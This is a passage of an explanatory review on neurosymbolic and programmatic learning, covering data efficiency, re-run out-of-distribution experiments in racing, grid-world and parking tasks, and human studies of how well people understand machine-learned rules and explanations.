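The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. Human experts labelled the mouse videos with 12 actions, but Shah and colleagues used only sniffing and the "nothing of interest" label, because the network did reasonably well on those. An expert wrote a rule to compute the basketball labels, so a program learning them has to imitate the output of another program. This should favour programs, but the network still did better.

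The network and the mouse program received the same measurements, including the distance between the animals, so they shared much of the human knowledge about which measurements matter. Only the program had operations that people had designed around those measurements, such as `DistAffine` and averages over a window of frames. On these tasks, these operations did not make up for the restrictions of the program's language.

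### Reusing earlier learning

The case for programs is stronger when a learner faces several related tasks. The programs in *HOUDINI* (Valkov, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2018) connect neural networks using operations such as `map`, and the system adds the trained networks to a library after each task. In one sequence of tasks, it learned to recognise a handwritten digit, then to count how often that digit appears in a list of images, and then to count toys in photographs. It could reuse its counting network for the toys, although that network had never processed a picture of a toy.

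"HOUDINI: Lifelong Learning as Program Synthesis" reports results on the counting tasks with 2, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent of the training data. Wherever earlier learning could help, HOUDINI made smaller errors than the neural methods for transferring knowledge between tasks, including when data were scarce. On the first tasks in a sequence, when its library held nothing useful, it did no better than the others. Writing a model as a program did not by itself reduce the need for data, which suggests that the improvement came from reusing the right parts of the library.

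The competing networks were also built to match the structure of one of HOUDINI's successful programs, which makes the comparison more informative. In a harder test, the system received a grid of images, each showing a speed limit or a digit, and had to predict the lowest path cost to every square. The table gives the typical error in these predictions.

| Model | Speed signs | Digits | Speed signs, after digits |
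|---|---|---|---|
| HOUDINI | 1.77 | 1.50 | 3.31 |
| Program's structure, with a reused image reader | 1.98 | 1.76 | 2.08 |
| Program's structure, trained from scratch | 4.96 | 6.49 | 7.00 |
| Recurrent network, with a reused image reader | 5.58 | 5.00 | 6.05 |

The recurrent network processed the grid as one long row of squares, so it had to learn which squares were neighbours. HOUDINI's language has an operation that updates each square from its neighbours, and repeating it gives the outline of a standard route-finding algorithm. A network with this structure and a reused image reader came close to HOUDINI on two tasks and beat it on the third.

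HOUDINI's large lead over the recurrent network therefore comes mostly from the structure and the reused image reader. The search found that structure in about 20 minutes per task, but people had already supplied the operation that made the structure easy to express.

The route test provides little evidence about learning from small datasets, because its training set contained more than a million grids. HOUDINI was also tested on larger grids, and on longer lists in the counting tasks, than it was trained on, so its results reflect both how well it learns from limited data and how well it handles unfamiliar sizes.

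### Learning a rule from fewer examples

*Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022) varied the amount of data more directly. Its system, NSIL (Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Learner), trains a network to read images while learning logic rules for combining the network's outputs. Each training example consists of two handwritten digits and a number, with no label for either digit.

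In the addition task, the number is the sum of the digits. In Even9Plus, the number is the second digit if the first is even, and the second digit plus nine otherwise. The table compares NSIL with a system that receives the correct rule in advance and only has to learn to read the digits.

| Task | Rule | 24,000 examples | 2,400 examples | 1,200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Learned | 97.6% | 94.5% | 87.8% |
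| Addition | Supplied | 97.6% | 94.9% | 91.5% |
| Even9Plus | Learned | 98.2% | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| Even9Plus | Supplied | 98.0% | 96.4% | 95.0% |

With plenty of data, a system that learns the rule is as accurate as one given the rule from the start. With 1,200 examples, learning the rule lowers accuracy by nearly four points on addition but does not lower it on Even9Plus. Cunnington and colleagues explain that Even9Plus is easier because its labels narrow down the possible digits more.

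NSIL was also more accurate than every purely neural competitor at all three sizes, although the neural methods trained faster. This is better evidence than the mouse comparison in two respects. The researchers tuned every method on separate data and repeated each experiment 20 times. Some of the competitors used the same image-reading network as NSIL and differed only in the part that combines the digits.

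However, people had supplied that part of NSIL with the relations `even`, `not even` and `plus_nine`, along with equality and addition. For Even9Plus, it learned one rule for an even first digit and another, which uses `plus_nine`, for an odd one. It only had to combine the supplied relations correctly, while an ordinary network had to learn from the examples that odd and even digits differ and that nine is the number to add.

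Cunnington and colleagues partly tested this by adding subtraction, multiplication, division and the relations `plus_one` to `plus_eight` to the language, none of which the task needs. NSIL still found the correct rules, so it can evidently ignore irrelevant knowledge, but the time it needed rose from 8 minutes to 16 hours. Every version of the language still included `plus_nine`, so the test does not show how well NSIL would do without it.

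A rule also cannot correct errors in perception. In another task, NSIL is given a collection of small sets, such as {1}, {1, 3} and {4}, and must determine whether it can choose at most two elements so that every set contains at least one of them. NSIL learned a correct rule from 1,502 examples. Its accuracy was 99.6 per cent when the elements were represented by images of digits, but 87.5 per cent when they were represented by images of clothing, because the network often misread the clothing.

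AutoSWAP, a 2022 system for behaviour analysis, uses learned programs to label training data rather than as the final model. Experts supply a DSL, some general rules about behaviour and a small labelled dataset. From these, AutoSWAP generates labelling functions, which are programs that assign rough labels to unannotated recordings. A classifier can then train on both the rough labels and the experts' own. AutoSWAP's developers reported that it outperformed existing approaches with a fraction of the labelled data. That comparison leaves out the time experts spend on the DSL and the rules, which is most worthwhile if they can reuse both for many behaviours.

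### Separating the program from the knowledge

Chaudhuri counts built-in knowledge among the field's strengths, since users can encode what they know about good solutions in the language. A reduced need for data could come from the language's vocabulary or from the form of the program. The distinction matters for the general claim that programs learn from fewer examples than networks do, though a biologist who wants a sniff detector may not care about it.

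*Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks DeepProbLog, Scallop and DomiKnowS, using digit addition as an example. People write the addition rule themselves, so good accuracy shows that the rule helps a network learn to read digits, but provides no evidence about whether a system can learn programs. DomiKnowS can train on labels for individual digits as well as the sum, and a fair count of the data would have to include those labels.

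Separating the two effects takes four models instead of two. The scores below are invented.

| | Without the extra knowledge | With the extra knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 70% | 85% |
| Program | 72% | 88% |

Giving the plain network the knowledge used in the program raises its score by 15 points, and the program's form adds another 3. A study that compares only the plain network with the full program would find an 18-point gain and might attribute all of it to the program.

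For Even9Plus, the network could receive extra inputs indicating whether each digit is probably even and giving the digit's value plus nine. The program learner could work with a language with only counting and equality. For the mice, the network could receive the outputs of the language's windowed averages, while the program could start from raw positions. HOUDINI's comparison comes closest to this design, because its competitors shared the structure of a successful program.

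All these experiments predate current foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data before being applied to a particular task. The competing networks started from random weights and had to learn what a "7" looks like. A current multimodal model can already read digits and add them, so NSIL's savings on those tasks matter less in practice now. Anyone choosing a method today would also want a comparison with a foundation model given the same few examples. The result is harder to predict for the mouse data, because tables of distances and accelerations look less like the material such models learn from.

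### When the primitives are prompts

LLM-Symbolic Programs, the decision trees with a written instruction at each node, use a foundation model's knowledge within the program. According to *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners*, they are more accurate than conventional interpretable models, older neurosymbolic programs, and a language model with a single automatically written prompt.

The gain over older programs and conventional models does not show that the program's form helps, because the language model has learned from an enormous amount of text and images that the others never had. Comparing the tree with a single prompt is more useful, because if both use the same language model, they have the same background knowledge and differ mainly in the tree. But the tree also contains more instructions and calls the model several times for one answer. One good control would be to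 write out the whole tree as one long prompt, and another would be to allow the single prompt the same number of calls.

The benchmark, which the same researchers built, may also favour trees. In its synthetic tasks, decision trees of varying complexity generate the correct labels, so a learner that builds trees starts with the right form. For some of the bird-recognition tasks, the researchers turned photographs into text by describing how each bird differs from other species. This ensures that the text mentions the distinguishing details, but it also leaves the learner less to work out.

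The test with the Palworld creatures avoids these problems because neither a tree nor a contrasting description produced the labels. However, it requires creatures that were not in the language model's training data. Newer models may have been trained on pictures and descriptions of these ones, so repeating the test with a current model would require new creatures.

### Writing a program or giving the answer

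The ARC puzzles test learning from a handful of examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. A system can write a program for the change and run it, or predict the new grid directly.

Li and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, compared these approaches with much of the background knowledge held equal. They trained two neural networks with the same architecture on the same artificial puzzles, one to write programs and the other to output grids. They generated the artificial puzzles by varying Python programs that solve existing puzzles.

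The network that wrote programs and the one that predicted answers directly solved different puzzles. Writing programs worked better when a puzzle required exact calculation or combining several ideas, and direct prediction worked better when the puzzle depended on a rough visual impression. A system that combined the two did better than either alone.

Programs have an advantage over directly predicted grids, whatever vocabulary they use, because a system can run each candidate program on the example pairs and discard it if it gets any wrong. Finding a program that passes can take many attempts per puzzle, so a fair comparison should also count computing time. The networks were small by today's standards, and the division of labour found in 2024 may not hold for current models, which can write a program, run it and revise their answer within a single attempt.

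## Re-run experiments on unfamiliar conditions

A policy can do well on new examples of familiar conditions and still fail when the conditions change. Out-of-distribution (OOD) tests check for this, for example by running a racing policy on a track it wasn't trained on. In three influential experiments, programmatic policies kept working after such a change and neural policies mostly did not. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues re-ran all three in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025). When they changed how they trained the neural policies, much of the gap disappeared.

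### The original results

In 2018, Verma and colleagues trained policies on an easier and a harder track in TORCS, the car-racing simulator, and tested each policy on two new tracks of similar difficulty. The programs that NDPS found completed all four new tracks. The neural networks crashed on all four, although they had been faster than the programs on the training tracks. On one new track, Ruudskogen, the networks crashed after an average of 3,232 metres of a 3,274-metre lap.

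The researchers also tested faulty sensors. They chose the two sensors that the program depends on and made them fail at random half the time. On the easier track, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing and the network drove 21.

A larger test followed in 2019, when Verma and colleagues trained PROPEL's programs and neural networks on five tracks, 25 times each, and ran the policies from every track on the other four. At least half of the programs finished in 10 of these 20 transfers, compared with 2 for the networks. However, eight of the transfers started from tracks that the networks had never properly learned, since most of them still crashed there after training. In the other 12, at least half of the programs finished in five transfers and at least half of the networks in two. The researchers wrote that their programs' generalisation "still leaves much room for improvement".

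Trivedi and colleagues set their staircase and marker tasks in a grid world called KAREL. Their system, LEAPS, learned programs on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 squares, and the researchers then ran those programs unchanged on grids of 100 by 100. On the staircase task and a maze, the programs earned the full reward of 1.00 on the large grids. A recurrent network with the same narrow view of its surroundings earned 0.00 on the staircase and 0.04 on the maze. Another network, which received the whole grid as input, earned 0.00 on both tasks, but the researchers had to retrain it from scratch on the large grid because its input size had changed, so its scores don't measure generalisation.

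Some programs also did badly on the large grids, because a program can overfit to the size of its training problems just as a network can. When the task was to add markers to the marked squares in a row, the programs' reward fell from 0.81 to 0.21. Trivedi and colleagues explain that the program they found repeated this step three times, because the training rows had three marked squares on average. In HARVESTER, where the task was to collect a marker from every square, the program was a fixed list of moves without a loop, and the reward fell from 0.45 to 0.00.

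Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, studied tasks that need a varying number of repetitions. In the task now known as PARKING, a car has to leave a space between two parked cars. The learned program is a state machine, which stays in one mode until a condition tells it to switch:

1. Drive forward and left until the car in front is within 0.31.
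2. Drive backward and right until the car behind is within 0.33.
3. Repeat these two steps until there is room to leave, then drive forward and right to straighten up.

The program handles a narrower gap by repeating the same code more times. After training on wide gaps, it succeeded in every test on narrower ones, while the neural policies generalised poorly. Inala and colleagues trained each method five times and reported only the run that did best in training.

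### Slower driving

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the racing programs coped with new tracks because they drove slowly. The original results fit this idea. In the 2018 results, the program's steering varied only about a quarter as much as the network's. In the 2019 results, the programs finished all eight transfers to the two tracks where the networks had the least trouble in training, but only two of the twelve transfers to the other three. A program trained on the twisting Aalborg track took 201 seconds to lap G-Track, one of those two easier tracks, while programs trained on G-Track took 94.

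To test the idea, Rajabpour and colleagues trained networks with a more cautious reward. At each moment the agent receives

$$r = V\,(\beta\cos\theta - |\sin\theta| - |d|)$$

where *V* is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and *d* is the distance from the centre line, with 1 at the edge. The original experiments used β = 1, and the re-run used β = 0.5.

Suppose a car is pointing straight along the track but is 0.6 of the way to the edge. It receives 0.4*V* under the original reward, so it gains by going faster, but −0.1*V* under the cautious reward, so it gains by slowing down. A network that learns from the original reward on an easy track may never need to slow down until it meets a sharp bend.

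| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 | 10 of those 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 | 9 of those 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 | All 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 | All 4 |

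Of the networks that learned G-Track-1, 76 per cent finished G-Track-2 and 69 per cent finished E-Road. All four that learned Aalborg finished both of its test tracks. These networks still received all 29 sensors, so those that finished the test tracks needed neither a program's form nor its short list of inputs to do so.

The cautious reward made learning less reliable, since 17 of 30 networks never completed a lap of the easy track. These failures show up in training, so an engineer could discard those networks before trying a new track, but would have to train more networks. Four successes out of four is also weak evidence. If each network had only an even chance of finishing a given track, all four would still finish it one time in 16.

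The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of speed. Halving β has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the penalties for driving at an angle and for drifting off-centre, so the networks may have learned to drive straighter and closer to the centre as well as more slowly. In addition, the results for the original reward come from the 2018 paper, so other differences in the set-up could have helped. However, the project page of Rajabpour and colleagues shows a network trained with the original reward crashing on E-Road.

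A defender of programs could reply that caution is a benefit of the language, which prevented fast, reckless driving without anyone having to redesign the reward. Verma and colleagues had already suggested that the restrictions on their programs act as a regulariser, which stops a learner from fitting its training conditions too closely. Rajabpour and colleagues agree that the programs were less well optimised, but they expect a program that raced as well as the network to crash on new tracks too. Nobody has tested this. A test would need a program with the network's lap times, and finding one would take a richer language or a better search.

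### A narrower view

For KAREL, Rajabpour and colleagues used a small network that took the same readings as the programs, such as whether the square ahead is clear, plus the agent's last action. The table gives average rewards on the small training grids and then on the large grids.

| Task | Programs | Recurrent network | Small network with last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb a staircase | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
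| Escape a maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Add markers along a row | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Visit four corners | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| HARVESTER | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The small network matched the programs on two tasks and beat them on two more. Like the programs, it failed on large HARVESTER grids.

The last action matters because different situations can look identical. An agent going up a staircase and one coming down can have the same squares around them, so a network without any memory must treat them alike. One remembered action is enough to fix this. For a staircase that rises to the right, the following rules work at any length:

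| Last action | Square ahead | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Either | Move |
| Turn right | Either | Move |
| Move | Wall | Turn left |
| Move | Clear | Turn right |

Trivedi and colleagues argued that decision trees failed on this task because they cannot express loops. But the simulator calls the policy to get a new action at every step, which is already a loop, so a decision tree could climb the stairs with these four rules. Rajabpour and colleagues make the same point about PARKING.

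They attribute the success in KAREL to sparse inputs, which remove misleading clues. A network that receives a whole 8-by-8 maze can link its actions to any of 64 squares, and some of those links will hold only in the training mazes. If it receives only the adjacent squares, it can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which also works in a larger maze. The test on the large maze allowed 100,000 steps, so the route could be very long. A simpler advantage of the narrow view is that the number of inputs stays the same when the grid grows.

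Yet sparse inputs cannot be the whole explanation, because the recurrent network had the same narrow view and learned the small maze perfectly, but still earned only 0.04 on the large one. The new network had a simpler memory, which was probably easier to train. Rajabpour and colleagues also tuned it carefully, choosing from 216 possible combinations of settings by the reward on small grids. Where possible, they trained it on every combination of starting point and goal. The re-run therefore shows that a network can generalise on these tasks, but not how much each change contributed.

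The successful network is also easier to inspect than most networks. Its input consists of four yes-or-no readings and one of five possible last actions, so there are only 80 possible inputs. Anyone could print its top-ranked action for each one, though a table of 80 rows would be harder to grasp than a program with one loop. The designers of KAREL's language chose those readings for the programs, and the network benefited from them too.

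### Tighter parking spaces

Changes to the neural policies helped least on the PARKING benchmark. Rajabpour and colleagues trained on gaps of 12 to 13.5 and tested on gaps of 11 to 12. The original benchmark only checks whether a policy is safe and reaches its goal, so they wrote a reward that encourages the car to approach the exit and heavily penalises unsafe moves.

| | Programs | Networks |
|---|---|---|
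| Number trained | 30 | 15 |
| Solved all 100 training cases | 2 | 6 |
| Solved all 100 test cases | 2 | 0 |
| Average success in training | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Average success in the test | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The networks' average in the test was slightly higher, but the programs did better if we count only policies that mastered their training conditions, as was done for TORCS. Two programs and six networks met that standard. Both programs solved every test case, and none of the networks did. If the kind of policy made no difference, the two successes would both go to programs one time in 28. That favours the programs, though a sample of eight is tiny.

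The same table makes the original result look less dependable. If two runs in 30 yield a perfect program, five runs will produce at least one about 29 per cent of the time. Inala and colleagues kept the best of five runs, so they may have been lucky, or their implementation may have worked better than the one used in the re-run.

Inala and colleagues tested whether more varied training would help the networks by widening the range of training gaps step by step until it included all the test gaps. The neural policy's test results improved at first and then declined, because it began to do worse even in training. Programs trained on a narrower range could outperform networks trained on the full one.

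The remaining gap may still come from the search rather than the form of the policy. The programs learned from a teacher that used a mathematical model of the car's motion, while the networks learned by trial and error. When Inala and colleagues fitted the same kind of state machine by direct numerical optimisation, without that teacher, it did poorly even in training.

### Whether a solution exists and whether training finds it

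In 2026, Rajabpour and colleagues presented a revised paper, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They argue that a kind of policy generalises if it can express a solution that works in the new conditions and the search can find that solution. In the three benchmarks, both programs and networks could express such a solution, and the changes to training helped the networks find it. Inala and colleagues drew almost the same distinction in 2020, when they wrote that state machines both contain a correct policy and make it learnable from limited data.

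According to the revised abstract, networks can match or exceed the programs' generalisation. For PARKING, the 2025 figures support this only if generalisation is measured by average success. As of December 2026, the teams that ran the original experiments do not appear to have published a reply.

In their 2025 title, Rajabpour and colleagues make a different complaint, that these benchmarks *undervalue* programs. They think programs would show a real advantage on tasks whose solutions networks struggle to learn, such as those that need a queue (a list of work still to do). As an example, they designed a sparse maze with corridors two squares wide. The agent does not always have a wall beside it to follow, so it has to remember where it has been.

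On mazes of 20 by 20 squares, a recurrent network earned an average reward of 0.09 over 30 training runs, and on mazes of 100 by 100 it earned 0.11. FunSearch, which uses a language model to propose programs, found breadth-first search after 21 rounds, and that program earned 1.00 on both sizes. Breadth-first search examines every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal.

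This result comes from a single run of FunSearch. The comparison also breaks the paper's rule that programs and networks should receive equally sparse inputs. The paper describes a task in which the agent can sense only the squares around it. But the instructions to FunSearch explained how to read the whole map of walls and the position of the goal, and the winning program used both. Before the agent took a step, the program planned a route by searching the map, jumping between distant squares. Breadth-first search was also almost certainly in the language model's training data, while the network started with no knowledge of algorithms. A fair test would give the network the map or restrict the program to local readings.

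Even a network with a map can have a built-in limit on the distances it can compute. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) trains graph networks on small planning problems and tests whether they solve larger ones. A graph network passes information between neighbouring points in rounds, so one with *L* rounds cannot compute a shortest path longer than *L*. If *L* is 30, it cannot compare the distances to goals 40 and 50 steps away. Breadth-first search has no such limit because it runs until it reaches the goal.

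A longer route is a different challenge from a new map. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests the two separately by giving language models shortest-path problems. It reports strong transfer to maps the models have not seen. Of the three older benchmarks, TORCS mostly tests new layouts, while the large KAREL grids and narrow parking spaces require a policy to keep going for longer.

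### Recombining familiar steps

Another kind of unfamiliar problem requires compositional generalisation, which means combining steps that a system knows separately. Programs should be good at this because they can join any two operations with matching types. Marra and colleagues nevertheless treat the idea that symbolic structure improves generalisation as a hypothesis that needs testing. They cite encouraging results in which systems went from adding short numbers to adding long ones, and from solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a few disks to solving it with more. They also note that the benefit depends on whether the built-in knowledge still holds in the new setting.

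Writing programs does not by itself give a system this ability. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, trained language models to write programs in a DSL for ARC puzzles. The models learned to combine operations from a handful of irreducible examples, roughly those that no shortcut can solve. "Flip the grid twice" would be reducible, because doing nothing gives the same answer. Ten times as much data with shortcuts did not help. Reinforcement learning afterwards preserved the models' ability to combine operations but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

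Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, let a network invent the language as well. Their Neural Language Interpreter (NLI) works as follows:

1. One network reads a few pairs of inputs and outputs and writes a sequence of symbols from a vocabulary that it learned in training.
2. A second network executes the symbols one at a time, applying the same machinery at each step. Longer programs therefore get more steps of computation.
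3. For a new problem, gradient descent adjusts the symbols until the program reproduces the given examples better.

Training penalises using many different symbols, which encourages NLI to build new programs from a small set of reusable parts. For instance, a system with symbols for "shift by 5" and "shift by 3" could shift a sequence by 8 without having been trained on that shift.

Macfarlane and colleagues tested this on sequences of 20 items. In one test, the systems learned to shift sequences by 1 to 5 places and then had to shift them by 6 to 10. In another, they trained on harder shifts of 7 to 9 places and were tested on easier shifts of 1 to 3. In a third, they learned single operations and then had to apply them one after another. The table gives accuracy on these unfamiliar problems. Every system in it was almost perfect on familiar ones.

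| System | Longer shifts | Shorter shifts | Two operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model-style learning from examples | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Whole program as one code, with gradient search | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| NLI, first guess only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| NLI, best of several sampled guesses | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

NLI's language is made of reusable symbols, but its first guess did no better than those of the other systems. Macfarlane and colleagues report that NLI reached strong accuracy on all three tests once gradient search refined the guess. Gradient search did little for the system that represents each program as a single code, so NLI needed both the language and the search to succeed. This agrees with Rajabpour and colleagues' explanation for the older benchmarks, and the two papers share an author, Levi Lelis.

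NLI also shows that programs can generalise without being readable. Its symbols have no names, and a neural network determines what each one does. Even after the search, the system runs a weighted blend of symbols at each step instead of choosing one. People designed the languages for TORCS and KAREL with operations they already understood, but anyone reading an NLI program would first have to work out by experiment what each symbol does.

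## Experiments with people

Researchers usually claim that people can read the programs their systems learn, though not the nameless symbols that NLI invents. Few have tested this claim on readers, partly because, as Kohler and colleagues point out, such studies are costly. Most existing studies use logic rules or formulas about time, which only partly resemble neurosymbolic programs.

### Comprehension as a test score

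Muggleton and colleagues based their measure of understanding on school comprehension tests, in which pupils read a passage and answer questions about it. They define a program's comprehensibility to a group of people as the group's average accuracy in classifying new cases after its members have briefly studied the program and can no longer see it.

By this definition, the same program can be easy for one group and hard for another. In a pilot study, 13 of 16 computer science students at Imperial College London answered every question correctly. The main experiment used 78 cognitive science students in Osnabrück, who had less training in logic programming and made more mistakes. The researchers excluded six others who answered "don't know" to more than half of the questions.

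The students read four short programs about family relations, each defining a relation called `p`, and answered seven questions about each program. Some students saw the words `father` and `mother`, while others saw `q1` and `q2`, with two-letter codes instead of people's names. The program was still on the page when the first question appeared, so the experiment tested memory less than the definition suggests.

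Average scores were higher with familiar names for all four programs, but the difference was statistically significant only for "grandfather", with an estimated gain of 1.55 points out of 7 (p = 0.03). The helper rule `p1`, which means "parent", did not help in general. It shortens "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three, but the benefit there was only marginal (p = 0.09), and only for students who saw the meaningless names and had not yet tried to name the relation.

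The researchers also asked the students what `p` meant. Those who knew scored higher on every program:

| Program | Average score, correct name | Average score, wrong name | Students with the correct name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 | 5.15 | 28 of 78 |
| Grandparent | 6.56 | 5.04 | 50 of 78 |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 | 5.78 | 54 of 78 |
| Ancestor | 5.75 | 3.08 | 32 of 78 |

Asking for the name before the questions did not raise scores in general, so finding the right name may be a sign of understanding rather than a cause of it.

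"Ancestor" was the hardest program, although its text is short. It is recursive, meaning that it refers to itself. It defines someone's ancestors as their parents and their parents' ancestors. Recursion does the same job as a loop, so the result suggests that using loops to shorten a program can make it harder to follow. However, "ancestor" always came last, so the students may also have been tired.

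### A rule people could use but not find

In a second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the "grandparent" relation as a problem in imaginary chemistry. The students received a list of reactions between substances, along with five positive and five negative test results. Metagol, an ILP system, had learned four rules from this material. Together, they define a pair of substances as "exothermic" if two reactions in a row lead from the first to the second.

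The researchers randomly assigned 43 students to two groups. The 22 students in the first group initially tried to work out the rule themselves, and only one succeeded. The 21 who failed averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new pairs. After they saw Metagol's rules, their average rose to 5.24 (p < 0.001). The second group, which saw the rules from the start, averaged 4.33.

The fairest comparison is between the two groups' first attempts, because the first group had practised by the time it took the second test. Putting the successful student back in raises the first group's average from 1.76 to 2.0, so the rules added about 2.3 points out of 7.

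Even that gap may overstate how much students learned from the rules. Five of the questions were true or false and two had four possible answers, so a student who guessed every time would average 3.0. The unaided students scored below that, probably because they often chose "don't know" or consistently applied a wrong rule. Still, the experiment gives good evidence that trained readers can apply a short learned rule that they could not find for themselves. The researchers present their system as the first to pass Michie's ultra-strong test.

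### Help with easy wins, trouble with hard ones

In the next study, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues first ran three trials teaching ordinary noughts and crosses to undergraduates, German school pupils and online workers. They found no consistent effect from the explanations. Many adults already played well, and the researchers thought the explanations had overwhelmed the pupils.

They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns to claim nine territories on three islands. Each territory has symbols for one or more resources, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Each winning set matches a line in noughts and crosses, but the resemblance is hard to see.

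An ILP system learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. A player has a "pair" when they hold two of the three territories in a winning set and the third is still free. To win in two moves, the player creates two pairs while leaving the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of them. To win in three, the player makes one pair that, once the opponent blocks it, leaves a position the player can win in two. The researchers translated the program's rules into sentences and pictures and adjusted them by hand, so participants never saw the program itself.

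Of 90 online workers, the analysis kept 58 with middling scores on a first test. Half of them practised with explanations and half practised without, though both groups learned which answers were right. The results depended on the type of position:

- For one-move wins, the explanations made no significant difference.
- For two-move wins, the group with explanations did better than the other group afterwards (p = 0.028).
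- For three-move wins, the group with explanations did worse after training than before it (p = 0.005).

The paper describes the last result as worse performance than that of people who learned alone, and it defines harm by comparing the two groups. But the p-value comes from comparing one group's performance with its own earlier performance. The benefit is also no longer significant at the 0.05 level after a simple correction for testing three types of position, which multiplies each p-value by three and gives 0.084 for the benefit and 0.015 for the decline. In a separate sample of nine students, only two of whom learned alone, the researchers found no significant effect.

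The researchers also asked some participants to describe their strategies in writing. Among online workers, 2 of 37 descriptions of two-move wins were good in the group with explanations, and 1 of 33 in the group without them. Nobody in any group gave a good description of a three-move win. If the explanations did improve the workers' play, few workers could describe what they had learned.

### The cognitive window

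Ai, Muggleton and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window", a range of complexity within which an explanation can help. They propose two limits, one on learning the rules and one on applying them.

The first limit assumes that people learn a set of rules by searching through possible sets, and that the search fails if there are too many. If a set contains *n* rules, the number of possible sets is

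$$m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

Here *m* is the number of templates for a rule, *p* is the number of known relations and *j* is the largest number of conditions in a rule. The game has four templates, two relations and at most two conditions, so there are 4 × 2³ = 32 possibilities for each rule. The researchers estimate from the written answers that the online workers could handle two rules, or 1,024 possible sets of rules, and the students four, or about a million. The strategy for three-move wins contains seven rules, which gives 34 billion possible sets.

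The second limit is the effort of applying the rules, which the researchers measure by adding up the symbols a person has to keep track of at every step. A board, for example, counts as 10 symbols, one for its name and one for each territory. An explanation should help only if using it involves fewer symbols than the simplest solution built from the rules of the game. Counting pairs is a shortcut for two-move wins because it avoids working through the opponent's replies. One-move wins have no shortcut, so the theory predicts that an explanation won't help with them.

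The researchers call the window a conjecture. It fits their results, but they estimated the limits of two and four rules from the same study it is meant to explain. They also count the lack of a significant effect on one-move wins as confirmation, although a small study can easily miss a real effect. A stronger test would set the limits using one task and use them to predict the results on another.

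### Teaching merging before sorting

In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, the same group tested whether the order of lessons matters. Participants sorted pictures of fruit by weight, but they couldn't see the weights and had to compare two fruits at a time on a balance. Merge sort, an efficient method for such problems, repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones.

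The analysis covered 79 of 124 online workers, chosen because their scores on a reasoning test were close to the average. They were in four groups of about 20. Two groups learned to merge sorted lists before they practised sorting, and the other two practised sorting first. In each pair, one group also saw explanations of merging based on a machine-learned program.

People who learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on scores for either task. Timing may partly explain the order effect, because every group took the sorting test last and those who learned merging first had practised sorting just before it. The researchers acknowledge that such effects are hard to rule out.

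They also compared each person's sequence of weighings with 24 sorting algorithms. Among people who learned merging first and saw explanations, the number using something like quicksort, another efficient method, rose from 7 of 20 in practice to 13 of 20 in the test. Without explanations, the number using something like merge sort rose from 2 to 9 of 20. The researchers argue that explanations helped people adopt better strategies. But they analysed many strategies and reported the most striking change in each group, so some of these shifts could be due to chance.

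### Explanations that only the judges liked

Experts wrote the templates for the explanations in the game and sorting studies. Ai, Langer and colleagues tried to automate this work with language models. An ILP system learned a strategy for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. Two language models translated the learned programs into plain English, another combined the translations into an explanation, and three models judged the results.

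The strategy is to choose the test that comes closest to splitting the suspects in half. With eight suspects, a four-four split yields 1 bit of information, while a one-seven split yields only 0.54 bits. Each participant's score measured the information their chosen test would yield, relative to the best available test. Participants practised on circuits, then answered questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list.

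The judges preferred the automatically written explanations to the templates from the game and sorting studies. However, some of the high-scoring explanations for one task contained a critical error because they ignored the structure of the circuit. The researchers checked the explanations by hand before showing any to participants.

The trial compared 40 people who studied alone, 62 who read the language models' explanations and 42 who read short explanations by experts. The researchers had registered their main tests in advance. They found no significant difference between the groups on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41).

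A separate, later analysis covered the 56 people who did well on their first question. On circuits, those with expert explanations outperformed both those who studied alone (p = 0.046 after correction) and those with the models' explanations (p = 0.038). The researchers call this exploratory, and one question is a weak basis for sorting people by ability. They suggest that the experts' explanations worked better because they were brief and stuck to the central rule, while the judges' criteria rewarded depth and detail.

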